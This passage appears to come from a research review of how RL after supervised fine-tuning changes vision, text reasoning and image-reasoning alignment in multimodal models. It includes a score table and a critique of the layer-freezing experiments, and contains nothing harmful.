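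When MATH-500 problems were altered so that the usual method fails, Kimi-K2's instruct version fell from 94.2% to 76.3% accuracy, and Llama3-70B's instruct version fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. These changes make the problems harder for any model, so a drop is evidence against instruction tuning only if the base version drops less under the same sampling and grading. The study also compares released models rather than running the same RL on the base and instruct versions, so it gives a reason to test transfer in matched RL experiments but little evidence about the results of those experiments.

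### Which part of visual reasoning improves

A better score on visual problems can come from seeing more accurately, reasoning better, or making better use of what the model sees. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, tried to separate these in three published training recipes, each with SFT on reasoning traces followed by RL. They measured vision by counting the questions a model answers correctly with the image but not with a black square instead. They measured reasoning with text-only mathematics problems. For the third, which they call vision-to-reasoning alignment, the model has to answer correctly both from the image and from a written description of it.

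| Recipe | Ability | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision | 38 | 47 | 42 |
| OpenMMReasoner | Alignment | 46 | 55 | 61 |
| OpenMMReasoner | Text reasoning | 63 | 78 | 78 |
| MMR1 | Vision | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| MMR1 | Alignment | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| MMR1 | Text reasoning | 63 | 60 | 62 |
| Revisual | Vision | 38 | 40 | 35 |
| Revisual | Alignment | 46 | 56 | 59 |
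| Revisual | Text reasoning | 63 | 81 | 88 |

Average accuracy on ordinary visual benchmarks rose at every stage in all three recipes. Of the separate abilities, only alignment improved with RL in every recipe, by three to eight points. Text reasoning improved much more during SFT than during RL in two of the recipes. So RL after a cold start can raise accuracy and improve how the model connects its reasoning to the image, without much improvement in reasoning over text. The better connection to the image is a substantive gain, because reasoning that ignores the image was one of the faults Chen and colleagues' student models seemed to have learned.

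The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions per measure. The standard error would then be several points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The vision measure can also fall when the model's vision hasn't gotten worse, because a model that gets better at guessing without the image loses credit for the questions it guesses correctly.

The researchers also looked for where in the network RL makes its changes. Copying the middle and late layers of the RL-trained model into the SFT model improved both alignment and text reasoning in all three recipes. They then repeated RL for one recipe with a third of the layers frozen at a time. Text reasoning rose from 26 to 34 with everything trainable, and it still reached 34 with the late layers frozen and 38 with the middle layers frozen. Alignment rose from 21 to 29 with everything trainable, and to 27 with the late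 layers frozen. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that the late layers are necessary for the gains. Zhou and colleagues' instruct model also improved whichever component they froze. RL seems able to produce similar gains in different parts of a network, so knowing where the changes are doesn't help much in judging whether the model has learned to reason.

None of the three recipes includes RL without the cold start, so we can't tell from the study which starting model is better. But its measures would suit Zhou and colleagues' experiment. A researcher could replace the picture of the box and the desk with a black square and a description of how far each object is from the camera. A model that can compare distances should pass this test even if its trace is short, but one that learned only to judge depth from pictures might fail.
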